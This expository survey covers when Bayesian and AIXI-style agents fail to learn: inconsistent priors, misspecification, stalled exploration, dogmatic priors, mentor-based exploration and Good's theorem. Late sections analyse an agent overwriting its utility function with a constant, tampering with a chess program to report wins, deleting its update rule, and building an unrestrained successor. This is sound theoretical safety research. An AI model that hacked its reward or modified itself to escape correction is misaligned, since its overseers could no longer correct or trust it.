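The evenly spread prior gave positive probability to every range around the true bias of 0.6, so statisticians would say that the truth is in the prior's support. This is enough for the posterior to concentrate around the truth if each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, but not if it has infinitely many.

David Freedman gave the first example in 1963. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/4, and each observation is the number of tosses it takes to get heads, which can be any positive whole number. Freedman constructed a prior whose support includes the true distribution, yet an agent that starts with this prior becomes certain that the probability of heads is 3/4.

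In a simplified version, the agent considers a bias of 3/4 and an infinite list of "capped" hypotheses, each of which matches the truth except that counts above some cap are impossible. A cap of 50 changes the true probabilities by less than one part in a million, and higher caps change them even less, so the prior gives positive probability to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth. But the data will eventually include a count above any given cap, which reduces the probability of the hypothesis with that cap to zero and leaves only capped hypotheses with higher caps. If their prior probabilities fall fast enough as the cap rises, they never become as probable as the bias of 3/4, even though they fit the data far better. A prior proportional to exp(−3ᵏ) for a cap of k falls fast enough.

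Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that this can happen with a prior that statisticians might use in practice. An agent estimates a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors have an unknown symmetric distribution. Its prior over error distributions is a symmetrised Dirichlet process, a standard tool, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For some smooth error distributions, the estimate swings forever between two wrong values, one on each side of the true value. The Dirichlet process gives probability one to error distributions concentrated on separate points, so when no measurements repeat exactly, the agent estimates as if the errors followed the Cauchy distribution. The two wrong values then tie for the best fit, much like the biases of 0.25 and 0.75.

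In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found two conditions that together exclude these failures when the observations are independent draws from one distribution. First, for every positive ε, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is below ε. Second, there must be a statistical test that distinguishes the truth from distant hypotheses with an exponentially shrinking error rate. The log-likelihood of a hypothesis in the first set falls behind that of the truth by at most about ε nats per observation. Because the set starts with positive probability, its posterior probability eventually exceeds that of any hypothesis that falls behind faster. The capped hypotheses fail the first condition because each gives probability zero to something that can happen, which makes its divergence infinite. The Dirichlet process fails it too, since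 a distribution concentrated on separate points has infinite divergence from a smooth one.

A designer therefore has to ask whether hypotheses near the truth give similar probabilities to everything the agent might see, including rare observations. This is easy to arrange for a coin, but much harder when the prior covers all possible shapes of a distribution. Freedman proved in 1965 that with infinitely many possible outcomes, nearly every pairing of a truth with a prior (in a topological sense) leads to failure. We can infer little from this result about priors that people choose with care, but it does mean that broad support alone is a poor reason for confidence.

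### Learning about other learners

An agent that plays against other learners has to predict strategies that may depend on their predictions of its own strategy. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game infinitely often, each choosing the best reply to its beliefs about the others. They proved that play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only its own strategy, if the true course of play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs. A player meets this condition if its beliefs contain what Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use.

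Giving every player a grain of truth is hard because each player's best reply must be among the strategies that the others consider possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply is then a strategy of the same type, so both players have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

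Matching pennies shows a deeper difficulty with learning to predict an opponent. Two players each show one side of a penny. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If both learned to predict each other's moves, both would win every round, which is impossible. They can avoid this contradiction only by choosing at random, but a Bayesian player has no reason to do so unless it thinks both sides are exactly equally likely to win.

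John Nachbar turned this kind of difficulty into impossibility theorems in 1997 and 2005. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise them as four conditions that no set of strategies can meet together in a broad family of repeated games:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The set contains simple variants of its strategies, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.
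- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

Leike and colleagues avoid the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. A program can query whether some program outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is clearly above or below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. If a program uses the oracle to find which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produces the other, any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, both outputs are equally likely and there is no contradiction. Programs with access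 to this oracle can play every computable strategy, as well as the best replies to beliefs about the whole set of strategies such programs can play.

Wyeth and colleagues explain that Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this set because the set fails its condition on randomising strategies. At step t, one strategy in the set queries the oracle for what program number t would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic program therefore eventually takes an action to which this strategy gives probability zero.

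The 2016 result concerns players who don't know what game they are in. If such players always take the action that looks best, they may never explore enough to learn, as the next section describes. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. Each player draws one possible environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then draws again. They prove that the probability that each player uses a nearly best reply converges to one. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the earlier work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the game is known and the players are ordinary Bayesians. Wyeth and colleagues give that proof in their 2025 work.

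Neither result gives a practical method. The oracle is only limit-computable, so a program can produce answers that eventually become accurate, but nobody can tell when they have. All players must also share the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real agents. A real learner facing an equally capable one will probably assign zero probability to its opponent's strategy. In that case, the behaviour of misspecified agents is a better guide to what will happen than the merging theorems.

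### Whose confidence the theorems describe

Bayesians often answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by citing convergence theorems, under which agents with different priors end up agreeing. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot objects that these theorems only describe a Bayesian's confidence in itself. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if different hypotheses predict different data, the posterior converges to the truth except on a set of cases with prior probability zero. But that probability comes from the agent's own prior. In Liang's extreme example, an agent is certain that a quantity equals zero. It will never learn any other value, but Doob's theorem still holds trivially because the agent gives all other values probability zero.

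Belot argues that the set of failures can be large by a standard that doesn't depend on the prior. Suppose a device shows heads or tails like a fair coin, but may break at some point and show tails forever. An agent thinks the probability that the device will eventually break is one half. A long run of tails makes the agent nearly certain that the device has broken, and the next head proves that it hasn't. Imagine a sequence in which a head comes each time the agent has become 99% sure. The device never breaks, but the agent concludes infinitely often that it has. The agent gives probability zero to the set of all sequences that would make it keep changing its mind like this.

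Belot calls an agent open-minded about a hypothesis if, whatever the agent has seen, some further observations would raise the hypothesis's probability above one half and others would lower it below one half. He proves that, for such agents, sequences of observations that cause endless changes of mind are typical in the topological sense. He concludes that Bayesian theory forbids a reasonable modesty, because it requires the agent to be certain that it will succeed.

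Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that topological typicality is a bad standard because it would require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. By this standard, a typical sequence of heads and tails has no long-run frequency, so even estimating a coin's bias by counting heads would fail on nearly every sequence. Adam Elga replies in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that Belot's argument depends on countable additivity, and that an agent without it can be open-minded and still give its own failure a positive probability. But Pomatto and colleagues showed that merging can fail without countable additivity.

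Belot seems right that the theorems cannot reassure anyone who doubts the prior. His typical sequences are less worrying if the data come from an ordinary physical process, such as coin flips, because the outcomes don't depend on how confident the agent is. But an adversary who knows the agent's prior could wait until the agent is confident of one outcome and then produce the other.

Other work describes when merging happens without relying on a single agent's confidence. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) characterises weak merging in terms of individual sequences that pass every statistical test of a certain kind. Vovk's *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2024) replaces the assumption of a true distribution with a betting game. Two forecasters announce probabilities, and a sceptic bets play money against each of them at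 those odds but may not go into debt. Vovk constructs a betting strategy for which, on every sequence of outcomes, either the two forecasts converge in total variation or the sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

This theorem gives no time bound, but *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2018) derives explicit bounds for forecasts of only the next observation, along with the betting strategies. These strategies can discredit the misspecified agent that is certain of a bias of 0.4. Suppose a rival forecasts 0.5 on every toss, and the sceptic starts with one unit of capital against each forecaster. After 1,000 tosses, the product of the sceptic's two capitals is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so at least one of them has grown by a factor of 148 or more, which discredits the forecaster it was bet against.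 If the coin is fair, that forecaster will almost certainly be the agent.

### Repairs for misspecified agents

One fix is to add hypotheses. If the agent that considers biases of 0.4 and 0.9 spreads even a small part of its prior over all biases, its forecasts will converge to 0.5. In more complex problems nobody can list every possibility, so statisticians have also looked for ways to limit the damage when the truth is not among the hypotheses.

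*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017), by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, describes an agent that fits curves to data whose true curve is a flat line. Some points lie exactly on the line and others scatter around it, but every hypothesis assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. Although the flat line is the best hypothesis available, the posterior moved to worse and more complicated curves as the data grew. This happened because an average of several bad hypotheses can forecast better than the best single one, so Bayes' rule can favour a group of hypotheses that are each poor. For example, an even mixture of forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 gives the correct probability of heads for a fair coin.

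Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is a tempered posterior, which gives the evidence less weight:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^η × prior odds

The learning rate η is usually between 0 and 1. At η = 0.5, two observations count as much as one does under the ordinary rule. Their method, SafeBayes, sets η from the data by checking how well hypotheses drawn from the tempered posterior would have predicted each next observation. In their experiments, it set η low when the problem appeared, and the results improved considerably. If the hypotheses do include the truth, a small η slows learning, because the agent needs about 1/η times as much data.

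Tempering does not help with either of the misspecified coins. The agent that considers biases of 0.4 and 0.9 still becomes certain of 0.4, only more slowly. For the agent that considers 0.25 and 0.75, the odds in favor of 0.75 become 3^(η(heads − tails)), which still swing without limit for any fixed positive η.

Stacking works better here. In *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018), Yuling Yao, Aki Vehtari and colleagues choose the weights on the hypotheses so that the combined forecast does as well as possible on held-out data. If a coin is fair and the hypotheses are biases of 0.4 and 0.9, weights of about 0.8 and 0.2 give the correct forecast of 0.5. If the hypotheses are 0.25 and 0.75, equal weights give the same forecast. The weights no longer express how probable each hypothesis is.

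If an agent considers only 0.6 and 0.9 as the probability of heads, its forecast for a fair coin can never fall below 0.6, however it weights the two. Someone has to notice the failure and add a hypothesis. Counting heads is enough to notice it, since an agent certain that the probability is 0.6 expects about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 15, and will see about 500. Bayes' rule does not include this check, because it compares the agent's hypotheses only with one another.

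## An agent that never tries the action that would correct it

In the coin examples so far, the agent received the same data whatever it believed. An agent that chooses its own actions also chooses what it observes, so a mistaken belief can lead the agent to avoid the only observations that would correct that belief.

Suppose an agent faces a bandit problem, in which it chooses repeatedly between two options. The safe option pays a dollar with probability 0.5, and the agent knows this. The unfamiliar option pays a dollar with probability either 0.8 or 0.3, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. The agent always picks the option with the higher expected immediate payoff. The unfamiliar option's expected payoff is $0.55, so the agent tries it. If that try pays nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the 0.8 hypothesis from 1/2 to 2/9, and the expected payoff falls to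 about $0.41. The agent then switches to the safe option. Because the safe option's payoffs don't depend on which hypothesis is true, the agent's belief stays at 2/9 forever.

If the unfamiliar option's true probability of success is 0.8, the agent has a 20% chance of failing on its first try and giving up. It can also give up later, for example after one success and two failures, so the total chance that it abandons the better option is about 31%. If someone then made it try the unfamiliar option 20 more times, it would have about a 99% chance of coming to prefer it.

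### Patience and uninformative prices

Looking further ahead makes this kind of failure rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and chooses among a finite number of prices. The seller maximizes expected profit over an infinite future, giving later profits somewhat less weight. Even this seller has a positive probability of settling on the wrong price forever.

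Suppose the two-option agent now plans ahead and values each reward at 95% of one a step earlier. After three failures in a row at the start, it gives the 0.8 hypothesis a probability of about 2.3%. Another try would lower its expected immediate payoff by about 0.19. Even if that try revealed the truth at once, the agent would see only a 2.3% chance of gaining 5.7 in discounted later rewards, an expected gain of about 0.13, so it stops trying the unfamiliar option. If that option is in fact the better one, this happens with a probability of at least 0.8%. A more patient agent needs a longer run of failures before it stops, but some finite run is enough as long as later rewards count for less. The agent makes no mistake by its own standards, because it expects to lose more by trying again than it would gain from the information.

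An agent can also keep collecting uninformative data. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) considers a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which. In one example, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both equal 0.5 at a price of 1, so sales at that price give no evidence about which curve is correct. A seller who gives the second curve a probability of 2/3, and maximises only the expected profit from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. Because the resulting sales never change the seller's belief, the price stays at 1 forever. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses 6% to 8% of the achievable revenue.

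Harrison and colleagues prove that prices can also converge to such an uninformative price from other starting beliefs. They report that Andrew McLennan found the same outcome in 1984 for a patient seller free to choose any price in a range. If the seller always chooses prices at which the two predicted sale probabilities differ by at least a fixed amount, the seller's belief converges to the truth exponentially fast. Two modified versions of the short-sighted policy keep total expected loss below a fixed bound, however many customers arrive.

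### When a greedy learner gets stuck

A greedy learner always takes the option that looks best on the data so far. If it tries each option once, and the truly best one gives a reward of 0 while another gives 1, it never tries the best one again. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves this for rewards of 0 and 1. An option that has succeeded once keeps an average above zero however often it fails afterwards, so it always ranks above the abandoned option, whose average stays at zero.

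Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, show that this can happen exactly when the true payoff table has a decoy. The learner knows a finite list of possible tables, one of which is true. A decoy is a false table that gives the correct average payoff for its own best option, even though that option is not truly the best. In the two-option problem, if the unfamiliar option really pays with probability 0.8, the table that lists 0.3 is a decoy. Its best option is the safe one, and both tables give the same payoff for that option, so playing it forever never exposes the error. If the unfamiliar option really pays with probability 0.3, there is no decoy, because a learner that keeps choosing it will find out that it is worse.

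Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each option has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of playing the decoy's best option forever. Without a decoy, the learner's total expected loss grows only logarithmically with time. Their learner fits payoffs by least squares rather than Bayes' rule, but it gets stuck for the same reason. Knowledge that links the options can remove decoys. For example, if a learner knows that the average payoffs of two options add up to a fixed total, it learns about both by playing either one. But for most of the standard payoff structures that Slivkins and colleagues examine, greedy learners can fail in almost all cases.

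### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

A broader prior and better planning might prevent such failures. The theoretical agent AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, takes both to the extreme. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler ones higher prior probability, as Solomonoff's prior does. It updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can compute AIXI exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments, weighted by the prior, though other agents may do better in any particular one.

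Simplicity here means the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language. For pure prediction, the choice of language hardly matters, since changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice can be disastrous for an agent that acts.

Their construction starts with ξ, the forecast that an ordinary AIXI gets by averaging over all its environments. It also needs a policy π that a program can compute, such as "always pull the left lever", and a small number ε. The environment ν behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν pays zero reward forever. The new prior, which Leike and Hutter call dogmatic, mixes the two in these proportions:

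weight of ν = 1/(1 + ε)  weight of ξ = ε/(1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment holds about 99% of the belief.

While the agent follows π, both ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. Their likelihood ratio is always 1, so the weight of ν never changes.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Leike and Hutter scale the value of a policy to the same range. Deviating from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from it, or 0.0099 in the example. Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ, and if that value is above ε, following π is the only optimal choice. If the left lever gives an average reward of 0.02 and the right lever would give 1, the agent keeps pulling the left one.

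Leike and Hutter give a starker example, in which an agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and earns 1 for each correct guess. Let π be a policy that gets only every third bit right. Random guessing would do better. The agent can work out each bit from its reward, so it has the information it needs to guess well. It still follows π because it expects to receive no further reward if it departs from π and guesses correctly.

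This prior gives every computable environment a nonzero weight, nearly 1% of what it had in ξ. Avoiding zero priors therefore does not protect an agent that chooses what to watch, although it was enough for one that only watches coin tosses. The agent's forecasts still converge as usual for the actions it takes, and it correctly learns how much reward π brings, but its beliefs about the actions it avoids stay wrong.

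An outsider could easily correct the agent by forcing it to deviate from π once. If any positive reward followed, the agent would drop ν immediately, because ν gives that observation probability zero. The agent may also deviate by itself if it comes to expect almost no reward from π, since it then has little to lose.

No accepted definition of a natural programming language rules out the one behind this prior, though Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural. With ε = 0.01, programs written for the ordinary language need only about 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. One may still object that nobody would choose such a prior. The theorem shows that giving every environment some probability is not enough to make a prior sensible, but it doesn't show that sensible priors behave this badly.

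### Asymptotic optimality

AIXI can also stop exploring under less contrived priors. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step never coming and spreads the rest over all possible steps, with earlier ones more likely. It discounts future rewards by 10% per step.

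At the start, trying the second action is worth about 0.59 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the second action will ever give a reward is now 1/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.46. The agent never tries again, even if the second action starts to give twice as much reward at step 200.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current position. The strong version requires the gap to go to zero with probability one, and the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. In a two-option bandit, the weak version lets the agent keep picking the worse option forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it does so shrinks to zero. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that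 AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter explain that an agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, and that without enough exploration the prior's biases remain. One exception is a fully observable environment with finitely many states in which every mistake is recoverable, if the agent looks further ahead as time passes.

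Recent work still treats this dependence on the prior as a basic feature of AIXI. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's exploration may end too early, and that its prior determines whether it avoids irreversible mistakes or makes them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. It proves that groups of such agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. The same problem seems possible here, since a policy can be the best response to a false belief about an action that no agent takes.

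### Ways to keep an agent exploring

The simplest remedy is to take random actions at a falling rate. This works in an ordinary bandit if the rate falls slowly enough, but Cohen and colleagues point out that it can fail in general environments. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never discover an effect that shows up only at ever longer intervals. Exploration can also shrink unintentionally, as happens when language models are trained with reinforcement learning.

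In Thompson sampling, which the game players in the previous section used, the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior, so how much it explores depends on how much doubt remains. After one failure, the two-option agent would still have a 22% chance of drawing the 0.8 hypothesis and trying the unfamiliar option again. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred would come from ξ, which could lead the agent to deviate from π and discover that no punishment follows. Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

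Thompson sampling can be slow, though. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared it with an approximation of AIXI in a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent has to find the single square that dispenses rewards. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found that square in the first 50 steps. It took far longer than the AIXI approximation to start collecting rewards, partly because it sticks with each sampled hypothesis for several steps. In the same grid, how much the AIXI approximation explored depended on its prior. When its model treated each square as a separate possible dispenser, it kept exploring after finding the only one.

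An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable hypothesis that is still plausible were true. It would keep trying the unfamiliar option until it had strong evidence against 0.8. According to Cohen and colleagues, optimism achieves weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments.

A knowledge-seeking agent explores when it expects to learn something. It measures expected learning by information gain, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of its future posterior from its present one. After one failure in the two-option problem, another try has an expected information gain of about 0.13 bits. Tor Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp explores in bursts whenever the expected gain is above a slowly falling threshold, and it is weakly asymptotically optimal. If the entropy of the prior is finite, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, so these bursts become rarer.

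In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible for agents whose actions are a fixed function of what they have seen. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that achieves it by exploring at random, more often when it expects to learn more. The proof requires that Inq look only a bounded distance ahead.

Whether an agent keeps exploring can depend on what it counts as knowledge. Aslanides found that agents rewarded for improbable observations became stuck watching a source of random noise, while an agent that sought information gain explored normally.

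### Environments with irreversible mistakes

All these remedies depend on the agent surviving its experiments. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, any strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable plan of any fixed length from that situation infinitely often.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent tries some plan only ten times, although the situation keeps recurring. There is a computable environment that matches the real one except that an eleventh try brings maximal reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it would skip the eleventh try there too and fall short of the best achievable reward. But an asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in every computable environment. The argument assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever. If it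 did, the agent could stop exploring.

If one of these plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each try, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries and is certain to be destroyed eventually, unless it loses the opportunity to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act. They prove a slightly weaker result for weak asymptotic optimality, which covers Thompson sampling and BayesExp.

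One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he could never find out. He and his coauthors conclude that it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring in a dangerous world. Asymptotic optimality is a poor measure of success in such a world, because an agent caught in an inescapable trap counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

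The theorem applies to agents that must treat every computable environment as possible. A designer who knows that certain actions are dangerous, or that certain miracles don't happen, can build that knowledge into the agent and let it explore the rest. The agent will then never find out whether the designer was wrong about the actions it avoids.

### Exploring with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, usually takes the actions it thinks are best but sometimes hands control to the mentor, more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero, and that in the limit Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

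Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid where about a fifth of the squares were traps, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed its mentor while deferring to it on about 7% of steps. It also outperformed Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and it can still destroy itself by generalising badly when it acts on its own.

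Ebtekar and Cohen add pessimism to this design. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a large loss, −L. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it believes it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. If its expected value falls below a threshold, a mentor takes over. A mentor also takes over at random to explore, with a probability that falls to 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

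Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to match its best mentor at almost all steps. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent acting on its own will never be the first to cause any event that a short program can detect. This resembles a useful dogmatic prior, because the agent keeps to familiar behaviour for fear of punishment while the mentors keep supplying evidence about alternatives.

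The drawback is that the agent can't tell good novelties from bad ones, so it may never reach a better result that depends on something no mentor would do. Nobody can compute this agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave practical approximations to future work. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

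## An agent that can rewrite its own learning rule

The agents in the previous section kept their learning rules but stopped learning because they avoided the evidence. An agent capable of self-modification can change its own goals, hypotheses, weights or learning rule, so it could also delete the part of its program that updates its beliefs. Its beliefs would then stay the same even if someone forced new evidence on it. Whether a capable agent would do this depends on whether it expects to gain from it.

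### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide to action than one based on less. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that an agent that maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how much it values an outcome, never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

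Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a horse race. An agent can bet a dollar at even odds that a horse will win, or decline. Before deciding, it can hear a tipster's forecast for free. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the agent would give the horse a 70% chance of winning after a forecast of a win and a 30% chance after a forecast of a loss. Without the tip, the agent gives the horse an even chance, so its expected gain is zero whether it bets or not. With the tip, it bets only after a forecast of a win, and its expected gain is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 20 cents.

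The proof generalises this comparison. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of the observation. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all of them, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each:

value of looking first = P(E₁) × value of the best act given E₁ + P(E₂) × value of the best act given E₂ + …

An agent that looks before choosing can still pick the same act whatever it sees, so looking first is worth at least as much as choosing now. It is worth strictly more unless one act is best for every possible result.

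An agent without an update rule has to make every choice as if it had seen no new evidence. Under Good's assumptions, an agent therefore never expects to gain by deleting its update rule, as long as running the rule uses no resources. If the rule does use resources, the agent can expect to gain by deleting it when the same act is best whatever the evidence shows. If the forecasts had moved the horse's chances only between 60% and 90%, the agent would have bet either way, and the tip would have been worth nothing to it. An agent that expects all future evidence to leave its choices unchanged would delete its update rule to save even a little electricity. A zero prior can produce this expectation, since an agent certain that a coin is fair sees no value in watching the tosses.

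### When free evidence can hurt

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that Good's proof assumes the agent is certain it will update correctly later. He imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalise on the opposite of whatever he observes. In the horse race, this prisoner would bet only after a forecast of a loss, so hearing the tip would cost him 20 cents on average. For the same reason, it may be rational for a self-modifying agent to freeze its beliefs in advance if it expects a bug or an attacker to corrupt its update rule.

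Skyrms shows that it is enough for the agent to trust its future probabilities, even if it doesn't know exactly how it will update. For example, if it learned only that it would later think rain 80% likely, it should think rain 80% likely now. He credits Paul Graves with extending the theorem to Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence.

Knowing a fact sometimes changes the value of the options. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary first would spoil the novel.

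Evidence can also hurt an agent if others predict whether it will look. The theorem requires that the agent's acts don't affect the probabilities of the states that determine their outcomes, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that this often fails in games. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent chooses between a black box and a white box and may first check whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to check, and $2 in the white box if she expected it not to. The agent considers both predictions equally likely. If it doesn't check, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it checks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average by the agent's probabilities before checking.

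Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception involving a clock with no markings and a single hand that points in one of 60 directions. A glance is accurate only to within one position, so when the hand points at 53, the agent learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these three are even, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. The reverse happens when the number is even. If a ticket on "even" or "odd" costs 60 cents and pays $1 if correct, an agent that looks will always buy the losing ticket, and it knows this in advance. The case works only if the agent cannot tell exactly what evidence it has received, since otherwise it could infer the hand's position. Philosophers disagree about whether such uncertainty is possible.

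Free information can also harm agents that use a range of probabilities and choose the option with the best guaranteed result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that in a single decision this happens only if the agent cannot ignore what it learns.

The proof also assumes that the later self will pick the act the present self would want, given the new evidence. This assumption fails for Skyrms's compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then chooses the worst act. A later self with different goals may do the same, by the present agent's standards.

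### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analyse when an agent would change its own goals. In their model, every action has two parts: what the agent does in the world, and its choice of policy or utility function for the next step. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1.

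Suppose each reward counts for 90% as much as one received a step earlier, and honest play earns an average of 0.5 per step. Honest play is then worth 5 in total.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time. After the command, every step scores 1, so the total is 10, the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that making this change is always optimal for such an agent. Afterwards it has no reason to play well, and in the worst case its only goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving its score.

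An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function, but it predicts that it will keep acting as it does now, however it changes its program. It values typing the command at 5, the same as leaving its program alone, so it may type the command by accident. Such an agent could delete its update rule and still expect to learn.

A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts what the modified agent would do. If the modified agent would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step, the command is worth only 1, and the agent doesn't type it. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal under the original utility function in all situations that actually arise. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The theorem by Everitt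 and colleagues covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, that its modifications affect what it observes only through its later actions, and that nobody else edits it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins.

"Optimal" here means optimal by the agent's own beliefs, so an agent can make an optimal change and still permanently lose the ability to update. Suppose an agent has the dogmatic prior from the previous section and expects punishment if it ever departs from a habit. If it is sure the habit will always yield enough reward to be worth keeping, it expects to lose nothing by replacing its whole program with the habit. After that, forcing it to deviate once would no longer correct it, because it would have no update rule left to learn from the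 result.

### Learning facts and protecting goals

In this model, ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. A policy specifies how the agent acts after anything it might observe, so an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule follows the same policy throughout. Good's theorem gives a realistic agent a reason to keep such a policy, because better information helps it pursue its current goal.

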